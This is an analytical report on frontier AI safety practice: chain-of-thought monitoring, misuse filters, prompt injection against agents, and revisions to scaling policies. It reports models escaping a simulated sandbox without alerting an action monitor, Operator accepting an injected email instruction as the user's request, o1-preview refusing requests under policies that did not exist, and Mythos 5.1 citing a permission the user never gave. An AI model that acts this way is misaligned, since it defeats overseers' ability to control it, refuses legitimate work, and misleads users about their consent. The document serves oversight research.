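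*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, gives some of the figures from a test in which AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Still, the result suggests that a developer that loses access to a model's reasoning can't rely only on watching its actions.

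### Whether new model designs are to blame

*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), published the day OpenAI released Astra, explained why the model's design had caused alarm. According to *The Information*, Astra had a new architecture that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. The technique, called recurrent depth, sends information through some of the model's layers repeatedly before the model writes its next token. This lets the model do more of its thinking in internal numbers, which researchers call "neuralese", and less in words. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

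Tomek Korbak and colleagues had warned about such designs a year earlier. But Astra uses only a small amount of recurrent depth, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, and OpenAI does not think the recurrence caused the decline. Korbak, who by then worked at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence rather than to the architecture or direct training on the chain of thought.

According to the LessWrong post, greater ability explains part of the loss but probably not all of it. Astra's score for maths without written reasoning is far above the earlier trend. OpenAI had also reported in March that reinforcement learning reduced controllability, yet controllability rose sharply in a model that had presumably undergone more reinforcement learning.

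OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) finds that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does making the base model better at predicting text. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. These findings make it hard to argue that architecture is irrelevant or that avoiding one technique would solve the problem, though they don't establish how much recurrent depth contributed to Astra's decline. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent.

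Developers' options depend on what causes the loss of monitorability. A company can decide not to use an architecture that hides reasoning, and competitors could agree to avoid it too. If the loss comes mainly from models becoming more capable, keeping the reasoning readable would mean giving up some capability or finding a way to train monitorability back in.

### What developers have committed to

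OpenAI has said the most about chain-of-thought monitoring, probably because it depends on it so heavily. It calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" of its research. In an essay quoted by *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the company's ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing". OpenAI is looking for ways to reverse the increase in controllability, and for methods that read a model's activations instead of its words.

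The other companies' positions are less clear. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon wrote the July 2025 paper with OpenAI researchers, but they were giving their own views, not committing their employers. No author listed an affiliation with xAI or DeepSeek, and DeepSeek had already trained R1's reasoning to be harmless. Google DeepMind's researchers offered their legibility and coverage measures to help developers see how design decisions affect monitoring. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that Claude models used to have much more control over their reasoning than OpenAI's models did, and suggests that accidental training on the chain of thought may be the reason.

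The July 2025 paper recommended that developers publish monitorability results in their system cards and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that under the EU's code of practice, developers file such evaluations with the AI Office. But neither the July 2025 paper nor OpenAI has specified how monitorable a model must be before a company can safely rely on reading its reasoning.

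*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets two demanding requirements for a developer that wants to base a safety case (a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe) on this method. First, the developer must show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down. Second, it must keep the written reasoning monitorable or train another model to translate it. AISI's maths test is a start on the first requirement, but skill at competition maths is weak evidence of how much sabotage a model could plan silently.

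The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends more research and common standards for measuring monitorability. But it acknowledges that training a model's reasoning directly might be the better choice, even if it made monitoring worse. Some loss of visibility might be worth accepting if such training reliably made a model safer, though the developer would then have less evidence about whether the training had worked.

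In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a possible way around this. They add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's answer, so that a reader can better predict that answer. This stage uses no monitor, so the model gets no reward for fooling one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. They have not yet shown that it works on a model as capable as Astra. Reasoning can also make an action predictable without revealing the motive for it, and detecting sabotage often requires knowing the motive.

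## Protecting released models against misuse and hidden instructions

Monitoring mainly catches a model that misbehaves on its own. After release, developers also have to deal with customers who want the model to do harm and outsiders who plant instructions where an agent will read them. Training the model to refuse helps against both, but the leading developers no longer rely on it alone.

### Teaching a model to reason about the rules

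Chat models mostly learned to refuse from examples. They saw many requests paired with good replies and had to infer the rule behind them. In December 2024 OpenAI described a method called *deliberative alignment*, which it had used for o1. It teaches a model the written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The method has four steps:

1. OpenAI takes a reasoning model without safety training and gives it a request together with the relevant part of the safety policy. The model reasons about the policy and writes an answer.
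2. A second model acts as a judge. It also has the policy, and it scores the results so that OpenAI can discard the poor ones.
3. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. The model must now recall the rules from memory.
4. In a round of reinforcement learning, the judge rewards answers that follow the policy. It can't see the chain of thought at this stage, so the model earns nothing for reasoning that merely looks good.

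Suppose someone about to travel asks how pickpockets distract people. A model trained only on examples may refuse because of the word "pickpockets". If the model can recall the rule, it can reason that the policy forbids helping a thief but allows advice on avoiding one.

OpenAI reported that deliberative alignment made models both harder to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests. These goals usually conflict, since the easiest way to block more attacks is to refuse more of everything. In figures OpenAI published with deep research in February 2025, o1 gave a safe response to 99% of the prompts in a public jailbreak test, compared with 89% for GPT-4o, and answered 79% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. The two models differ in many ways, so deliberative alignment may not explain the whole gap.

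Averages like these make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker can pick whichever jailbreak works best. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which covers the company's first agent for using websites, reports scores on the same jailbreak test but counts only the most effective tenth of the techniques for each prompt. GPT-4o scored 0.37 out of 1, and Operator did better at 0.66. But Operator, which OpenAI had deliberately made cautious, answered only 55% of the harmless requests in OpenAI's standard test, while GPT-4o answered 90%.

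Reasoning helps because many jailbreaks disguise a request, and a model that works through the text has a chance to recognise the real one. It can also weigh a borderline case instead of reacting to a keyword. But reasoning can also lead a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The model may build on a false claim or a clever argument in the prompt, and a small mistake can compound over a long chain of reasoning. If users can read the reasoning, they can also see which rule stopped the request.

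A model that recalls rules from memory may get them wrong, which could explain why OpenAI's monitor found o1-preview refusing requests because of policies that did not exist. The fine-tuning step also trains the chain of thought directly, so a sentence about safety policy in a model's reasoning may be partly a learned habit, which makes it weaker evidence of why the model answered as it did.

OpenAI kept the method for o3 and worked with Apollo to adapt it to train models against scheming. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI began rewarding models for giving the most helpful answer that is still safe, such as general information without the dangerous details, instead of choosing between full help and a refusal. Researchers are still studying the unsafe behaviour that remains after the original method. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes this behaviour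 to the base model underneath the safety training and proposes a correction applied while the model is running.

Newer models don't always refuse harmful requests more reliably than older ones. Anthropic found in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors. The model did better on Anthropic's chat site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, but a company that builds a product on the model can leave those instructions out.

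### Filters on what goes in and what comes out

A classifier doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it can stop an exchange even if a jailbreak has worked completely on the model. An attacker then has to get past both systems with the same text.

To build the kind of classifier it put into service in May 2025, Anthropic first writes a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model uses the list to generate many sample conversations, including translations and rewordings, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these. When a new danger appears, the company can change the list and generate new samples. The output classifier checks an answer as the model writes it and can cut the answer off partway.

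Anthropic published test results for its classifier system in early 2025, some months before deploying it. Of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against a model without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded against one with them. The system refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary customers' requests and added about 24% to the cost of running the model. In January 2026 Anthropic described a cheaper version that refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a rate low enough for a developer to leave the filter on for all users.

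Cybersecurity is harder to filter than biological weapons. Few customers have an innocent reason to ask about making a pathogen more dangerous, but programmers look for security flaws every day, and the search is the same whether they intend to fix the flaw or exploit it. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the announcement of its June release, Anthropic said, for example, that it had set the filters to err on the side of blocking and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said only that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared with the 0.38% or used to tell how often the filters were wrong, because a session can contain many requests and some of the blocked ones may have been dangerous.

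Anthropic made false alarms less annoying by having an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer requests that trigger Fable 5's filters. A programmer whose harmless question triggers the filters therefore gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none.

It can be hard for users to notice when a classifier passes their request to a weaker model. The US government placed export controls on Anthropic's models in June after the discovery of a jailbreak, and when Fable 5 returned in July, many users thought it had become less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking company found within a day that the model was the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic itself reported that the filters lowered the model's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points on tasks unrelated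 to hacking. paddo also noticed that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 had succeeded against the fallback model. Passing suspicious material to a weaker model helps prevent misuse of the stronger model's abilities, but the weaker model may be easier to fool.

Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the filter introduced with Fable 5's return blocked the jailbreak that led to the export controls in over 99% of cases. A developer can thus block a known jailbreak quickly, but this figure doesn't measure how well the filter would work against a technique that nobody has reported yet.

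Developers also filter the chain of thought. A reasoning model may work through dangerous details before deciding to refuse, so its reasoning can be more harmful than its answer. A developer that avoids training the reasoning to look harmless, so that it stays useful for monitoring, has a strong reason not to show users the original. For deep research, OpenAI had a second model, o3-mini, summarize the reasoning for users, and tested that model for forbidden content as well.

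Each of these filters checks only a single exchange or conversation. A user can spread a harmful project over many conversations, each of which looks innocent. OpenAI therefore combines automated and human review to look for patterns of abuse, and it can restrict or close the accounts responsible. This process is slow, so some of the harm may happen before OpenAI acts, and a banned user can try to return under another name.

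### Who gets the model without the filters

Filters screen the content of a request without checking who sent it. A hospital's security staff and a criminal may send the same request, so any filter setting will either obstruct the hospital or help the criminal. Under vetted access, the developer checks customers first and relaxes the filters only for those who pass.

Anthropic has built its most capable releases around giving selected users access with fewer safeguards. In June, in collaboration with the US government, it offered a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted. In September it had a programme for vetted life scientists and planned to relax the cybersecurity filters for vetted users of Mythos 5.1 soon afterwards. By November it had expanded both programmes, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable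 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working in biomedicine or cybersecurity to apply. In December 2025, OpenAI announced plans for a similar cyberdefence scheme.

Each expansion of access lets more defenders use the model's full abilities, but it also means more accounts that criminals could steal and more employees who might misuse the model. How well vetting limits these risks depends on how strict the checks are, and outsiders know little about that.

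Anthropic also sells this ability in a narrower product, Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for flaws and suggest repairs that a person then reviews. Any business on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use it without getting open-ended access to the model. Since Opus 5, Anthropic has also let everybody use its models to look for vulnerabilities in source code, while its filters still aim to block riskier steps. That limit seems sensible, because finding flaws is the part of the work that defenders need most. But it still helps attackers, who can use a list of flaws to decide where to begin.

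Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, but still reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than Opus 5 had. It found no jailbreak of critical severity. But a more capable model needs an even wider margin, and at some point the filters would block so much legitimate work that the product would lose much of its value.

In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause in a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they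 test them. The pause pushed back some launches. It is separate from the delay to the training of Anthropic's next model, described in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Anthropic's pause is a rare public case of a safeguard test stopping a release, and the company had strong commercial reasons to continue. The passage includes no score that the classifiers must reach, so outsiders can't tell how far short they fell or when the pause should end. Anthropic could still offer a new model to vetted organisations, because the pause applies only to general release.

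### How hidden instructions reach an agent

Filters and vetting guard against malicious users, but in a prompt injection the user is usually the victim. A language model receives its user's request and the web page it is reading as one stream of text, and nothing in the basic design distinguishes instructions from information. The model has to learn the difference in training, and it sometimes gets it wrong.

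In a harmless example from OpenAI's Operator card, the user told the agent to check an email account. One message, titled "Instructions for OpenAI Operator: Open this email immediately", contained instructions to fill in a survey. Operator stopped and asked the user whether to go ahead.

OpenAI presented this as a success, and the user was safe. But Operator described the survey as something the user had requested, so it had apparently accepted the email's instruction as genuine. Its habit of asking before acting protected the user. If the email had contained an instruction that Operator would have followed without asking, the user might never have known.

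### What OpenAI built into its first agents

OpenAI tested Operator, released in January 2025, on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. Without protections, the model fell for 62% of them. Adding warnings to its instructions reduced this to 47%, and the final version, which OpenAI had also made more resistant, fell for 23%. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

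A separate monitor, which checks the screen and pauses the agent when it detects a possible injection, caught that attack. In a test on 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions, the monitor missed only one, which Operator had not fallen for. It wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about one in 300, so a user with a long task could expect an occasional needless interruption.

The monitor's 99% catch rate probably overstates how well it would work against new attacks. In one red-teaming session, testers found new attacks, and the catch rate was only 79% until OpenAI updated the monitor. The update took just a day, but an attacker with a new method could have used it during that time.

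OpenAI also assumed that some attacks would get past both the model and the monitor, so it limited what a deceived agent could do. Operator asks the user for confirmation before it sends an email, completes a purchase or does anything else with consequences outside the browser. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. It refuses some tasks outright, including bank transactions. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" pauses the agent when the user stops paying attention or leaves the page.

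These measures also protect users from the agent's own mistakes. Before adding them, OpenAI gave the model 100 everyday tasks and found 13 errors, five of them hard to reverse or possibly serious. In one, the model set a reminder to take medicine for the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. It kept the same protections when it moved Operator to the o3 model.

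Deep research, released the following month, could read the web but not shop or send email, so the main dangers were false answers and leaked data. The ban on making up web addresses addressed one way data could leak. OpenAI also trained the model to ignore planted instructions and tested it with simple ones, such as an order to answer only "hacked". Before this training, 1.5% to 4% of the text attacks succeeded, as did 5% to 19% of the attacks in tests that included images. Afterwards, most types of attack never succeeded, and the worst result was one success in 38 tries. The image tests had fewer than 40 examples each, so they could easily have missed an attack that works a few per cent of the time.

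In July 2025 OpenAI combined both products in ChatGPT agent, which could also run commands and open a user's files. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares it with the two versions of Operator. The table shows how often attacks on the model succeeded when it used a visual browser and had no monitors or other protections around it.

| Type of attack | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
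|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Stealing data already in the conversation | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| Stealing data the agent first has to fetch | 42% | 25% | 33% |

The new agent was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions but worse than the o3 version of Operator at protecting data, although it had access to more of it. OpenAI made up for this with restrictions that work even if the model has been fooled. The agent's command line could only download images and certain datasets, which made it hard to use for sending data out. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, which removed one store of personal information. The agent became very reliable at asking for confirmation before the most serious actions, doing so every time before a financial transaction and 99.9% of the time before sending an important message.

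Such restrictions are the most dependable defences because they don't require anybody to recognise an attack. They also make an agent less useful, and OpenAI said at launch that it might revisit several of them. Some don't carry over to other products. When OpenAI offered Operator's model to outside developers in March 2025, it warned that they could change the model's standing instructions and run it outside a browser, directly on a computer, where a successful injection could do more damage. OpenAI gave developers its safety checks and recommended an isolated environment, which they had to set up themselves.

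Supervision is also less practical for today's agents. Watch mode is tolerable for a ten-minute task but defeats the purpose of an agent that works alone overnight. People who have to approve dozens of harmless steps may stop reading the requests. A model that judges whether it has approval can also be wrong. Anthropic found through internal monitoring that Mythos 5.1 had quoted a permission the user never gave. Software outside the model can enforce a confirmation more reliably.

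### The latest results

By 2026 some models had become much harder to fool with hidden instructions. The best figures come from Anthropic's own tests and a benchmark by Gray Swan. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, gives the computer-use results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the results for Opus 5, which came out in July.

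| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use, one attempt | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% |
| Computer use, one attempt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% |
| Computer use, one attempt | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% |
| Browser use, no extra safeguards | Claude Mythos Preview | 1 of 148 |
| Browser use | Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 129 |
| Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
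| Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

Longer reasoning explains little of this. It reduced the computer-use rate for Opus 4.6 from 20.0% to 17.8% and made almost no difference to Mythos Preview. Anthropic counted resistance to injection in coding, browser use and computer use among the largest safety gains of Opus 5. In September it reported that Mythos 5.1 did even better on the outside benchmark.

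Some other developers' models are more vulnerable. In another benchmark covered by *Prompt Injection Robustness*, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against Mythos Preview and up to 75.6% of the time against Google's Gemini models. Malicious instructions usually reach agents through tools and outside content. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse against instructions that arrived this way than against those typed directly into a chat, which it rarely followed, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

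Some attacks may still succeed against Opus 5, even though none did in the 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent samples of what attackers do, a true success rate of 2% would still produce no successes about 7% of the time. Real attackers also don't choose their instructions at random. They can open an account, test instructions on the agent in private, and publish only the version that works.

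Even a small success rate matters because agents read so much. If people give an agent a million tasks a day, and one task in a thousand brings it to a page with a hidden instruction, it will encounter 1,000 such instructions a day. If 0.5% of them work, the agent will act against five users a day, or about 1,800 a year. These cases probably wouldn't be spread evenly across attacks. One reliable instruction on a popular page could affect thousands of people before anybody notices, while hundreds of other attacks fail completely.

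A successful attack can also do more damage now. A hijacked Operator could send an embarrassing email from a browser tab that its user was supposed to be watching. A coding agent in 2026 may hold the passwords to a company's servers and run unsupervised for hours. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. If so, a company that uses agents has to decide how much access it is willing to lose control of and give the agent no more than that.

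## How the scaling policies were rewritten

A company writes a scaling policy so that it doesn't have to decide under commercial pressure whether a model needs stronger protections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote their first policies for chatbots, and between October 2024 and July 2026 they issued twelve new versions. Reasoning models and agents prompted some of the changes. Others had causes such as rules that were hard to follow, pressure from competitors, and second thoughts about which dangers the policies should cover.

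| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Six months between rounds of tests instead of three |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2 | Deceptive alignment; levels for instrumental reasoning |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Two thresholds for AI research instead of one; new threshold for state weapons programmes |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Persuasion dropped; Safeguards Reports; misalignment during internal use; clause on rivals |
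| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3 | Harmful manipulation; interference with operators |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Company plans separated from advice to the industry; Roadmap; Risk Reports |
| 2 April to 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | Revised thresholds; more outside oversight of Risk Reports |
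| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Levels that give an earlier warning |

### When to test

The first policies scheduled tests largely by effective compute, which suited reasoning models badly. OpenAI dropped the schedule in the second version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under this version, the company tests any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless it has already dealt with the risks. This covers every major model it plans to release and old models with significant new features. It also covers agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them.

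In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it changed its policy partly because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run. It therefore runs automated tests on every covered model. Each test has a preset score which indicates that the model may have reached a capability threshold. If the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, experts investigate further, for example with laboratory studies. Automated tests can keep up with frequent releases, but they can be as inconclusive as Anthropic's quick biology tests.

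OpenAI also gave more detail on how thoroughly its testers should probe a model's capabilities. They should use the model's most capable settings, the best available scaffold and a version that rarely refuses, and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. This is sensible for models whose scores rise with inference compute, though OpenAI set no minimum amount of compute or number of attempts.

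Small updates are harder to handle because OpenAI's policy covers them only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability, and no one can detect such a gain without testing the model.

Anthropic instead based version 2.0 of its scaling policy on a review of its own first year, although the policy took effect 33 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, a product built around written reasoning. Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days late and found that the extra time improved them, so it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to write out its reasoning or choosing the best of several answers.

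The review also cast doubt on the six-fold safety margin behind the original schedule. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and it conceded that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It thought this posed little risk for the time being because abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but o1-preview had just weakened that assumption.

The longer interval probably made little difference in practice, because by 2026 Anthropic was releasing a major model every couple of months and testing each one.

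### Which dangers to track

OpenAI now applies its full safety process to a danger only if it meets five conditions. A model's ability must plausibly be able to cause harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure that ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People must not have been able to cause the same harm with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must happen immediately or be impossible to stop once it has begun.

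Three categories met these conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High for models that make an existing danger significantly worse and Critical for models that create an unprecedented one. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no operational role in its work.

In one of the largest changes, prompted by agents, OpenAI split the 2023 framework's single category for model autonomy into three. It fully tracks the first, self-improvement. The other two, acting alone over long periods and surviving and spreading without human help, became "research categories", for which OpenAI promised better tests but not the same protections. It also added sandbagging and undermining safeguards to the research categories. OpenAI argued that it did not yet understand well enough how a long-running or self-replicating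 agent would cause severe harm. That may have been true, but the change left several of the dangers most closely connected with agents under the weaker rules.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the same list for an unrelated reason. The company considered it impossible to study nuclear weapons development fully without classified information.

Dropping persuasion had no obvious connection with reasoning models either. OpenAI argued that much of the problem needs a society-wide response, that it already prohibits political manipulation, and that persuasion did not meet its conditions for severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced and quoted OpenAI's old definition of Critical, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could surely do severe harm. OpenAI's case is stronger for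 the models it had in 2025, but it could have kept persuasion as a research category with little downside. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's own o3 model recommended at least that.

Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a critical level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could use to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, then brought manipulation back into the company's rules, with sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) wrote this document to explain how its practices match new legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for handling the most serious risks.

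OpenAI and Anthropic both defined more precisely when AI speeds up AI research too much, a question that agents had made urgent. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. One way to reach the Critical threshold is to produce a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

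Version 2.1 of Anthropic's scaling policy had separate thresholds for fully automating entry-level research and for dramatically accelerating progress. By version 3.0, the threshold was AI that compresses two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's threshold is therefore a two-fold acceleration and OpenAI's is five-fold, so AI would probably reach Anthropic's first, although the two companies measure from different starting points.

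Readers noticed that Anthropic's wording could also refer to doubling the productivity of researchers, which would be easier to achieve. Suppose half of all progress comes from researchers' work and half from additional computing power. If AI doubles the researchers' contribution, overall progress becomes only 1.5 times as fast, and two years' worth still takes 16 months. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the overall rate of progress.

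### What to show before a release

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI measured its protections by rerunning the capability tests on the model with those protections in place. Refusing to answer lowered the model's score, but a low score didn't show that a determined attacker would fail. In the second version of the framework, OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and replaced it.

OpenAI now writes a Capabilities Report on what the model can do. For a model that reaches High, it also writes a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, evidence of how well those protections work and an estimate of the remaining risk. For example, OpenAI can argue that jailbreaks fail, that monitors catch misuse in time or that only trustworthy customers have access. It can support these claims with red-teaming results or figures on how quickly it fixes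 a known jailbreak.

OpenAI made this change because models in general were becoming more capable. It expected its next models to be dangerous without safeguards, so it needed a way to judge the safeguards themselves. It acknowledged that the two reports parallel ones in Anthropic's updated policy and that a framework from Meta had informed its five conditions.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from the time, found the new structure clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it concluded that the framework "isn’t much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not set out how confident it must be that a safeguard works. The framework's text supports this criticism. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing a model rated High, but the safeguards the framework lists are only examples, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

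### Models that might resist control

All three companies also wrote rules for models that might work against the people running them. In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a section on *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing others. It set two levels for *instrumental reasoning*, the ability to work out which intermediate steps would serve a goal, possibly including hiding something from an overseer.

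A model reaches Level 1 if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out that it would seriously undermine human control. To protect against this, the company proposes automatically monitoring the model's chain of thought. A model reaches Level 2 if it is so capable that Google DeepMind can't rule out the same outcome even with this monitoring.

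Google DeepMind later described this approach as exploratory, with good reason. Its levels depend on what the company can't rule out, which is hard to turn into a test score. The company had no established protection for a model at Level 2, so if a model reached that level, the company would have to research protections rather than follow a set procedure. The plan also relies on models writing down their important reasoning. In a single generation, Astra became much better at hard maths without written reasoning, so a model might go from Level 1 to Level 2 with very little warning.

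In version 3, Google DeepMind also considered models that interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. It extended its safety case reviews, previously done before public releases, to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. A review before public release is too late if the danger comes from an agent inside the company. Version 3.1 then added capability levels below the critical ones to give an earlier warning, which is useful when protections take months to build and capabilities can jump from one model to the next.

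OpenAI linked its protections against misaligned models mainly to hacking ability. A model that can break out of a sandbox or disable a monitor could weaken OpenAI's defences against every other danger. A model rated High for cybersecurity therefore needs protections against misalignment before large-scale internal use, as well as protections against misuse before release. A High rating in the other two categories doesn't automatically require protections against misalignment, but OpenAI listed a separate report on misalignment as a possible response if a High model could also act alone for long periods.

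OpenAI can meet the requirement by arguing that the model isn't capable of acting alone, has good values, or reliably follows instructions. It can also argue that people and other AI systems would catch dangerous behaviour, or that the model lacks the access it would need to cause harm. One suggested form of oversight is to let people read the model's reasoning, provided that reasoning is faithful. This approach looked less promising after OpenAI tested Astra than it had in April 2025.

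The forum post described the attention to misalignment during internal use as much better than the single sentence in the old framework, but the suggested protections as inadequate. The requirement also depends on the phrase "large-scale internal deployment", which OpenAI did not define. It does not clearly cover a model that researchers are still testing, even though such a model may have tools and a way to reach the internet.

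Once a model could automate entry-level research, Anthropic's policy had required the company to argue that misalignment risk was under control. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice version of that argument. The report, which METR reviewed, concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models in the summer of 2025 was very low but not negligible. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised similar reports for all clearly more capable models. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had judged the model still below the threshold. Anthropic said it was becoming harder to establish that a model was below the threshold, and that its judgement was more subjective than it would like. These reports became the basis of the Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced two weeks later.

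### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI's second framework lets it adjust the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

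This is an argument about marginal risk, the danger that OpenAI's model adds to what already exists. If anybody can download a model that gives detailed help with a weapon, filters on ChatGPT prevent less harm than before but still inconvenience legitimate users. Competition seems a better explanation for the clause than anything about how reasoning models work. OpenAI named no rival, but DeepSeek had published R1's weights three months earlier.

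The clause could still lower standards across the industry. A company can easily stay more protective than a rival that has almost no protections. If several companies adopted the same rule, the least careful one could set the standard for all, with the others staying slightly above it. The duty to announce a change is valuable because it would at least let outsiders see standards falling.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce this. The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

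### What Anthropic promises to do alone

Anthropic dealt with the same problem by rewriting its whole policy. In 2023 it had hoped that firm rules would make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of release, and that other companies would copy the rules. It also expected governments to act in response to dangerous capabilities by the time the most demanding protections were due.

Anthropic thinks the first two hopes were largely fulfilled. But it found that governments had moved slowly and come to put competitiveness first, which left Anthropic with some requirements that no company could meet alone. For example, it cited a RAND report that described protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

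Version 3.0 therefore has two sets of measures. The first is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second is more ambitious and lists the protections that Anthropic thinks would manage the risk adequately if the whole industry adopted them. For example, if a future model needed protection from the best-resourced intelligence services, the old policy would have required Anthropic to provide it or stop. The new policy allows Anthropic to recommend that protection for the whole industry, do what it can alone, and publicly describe the gap.

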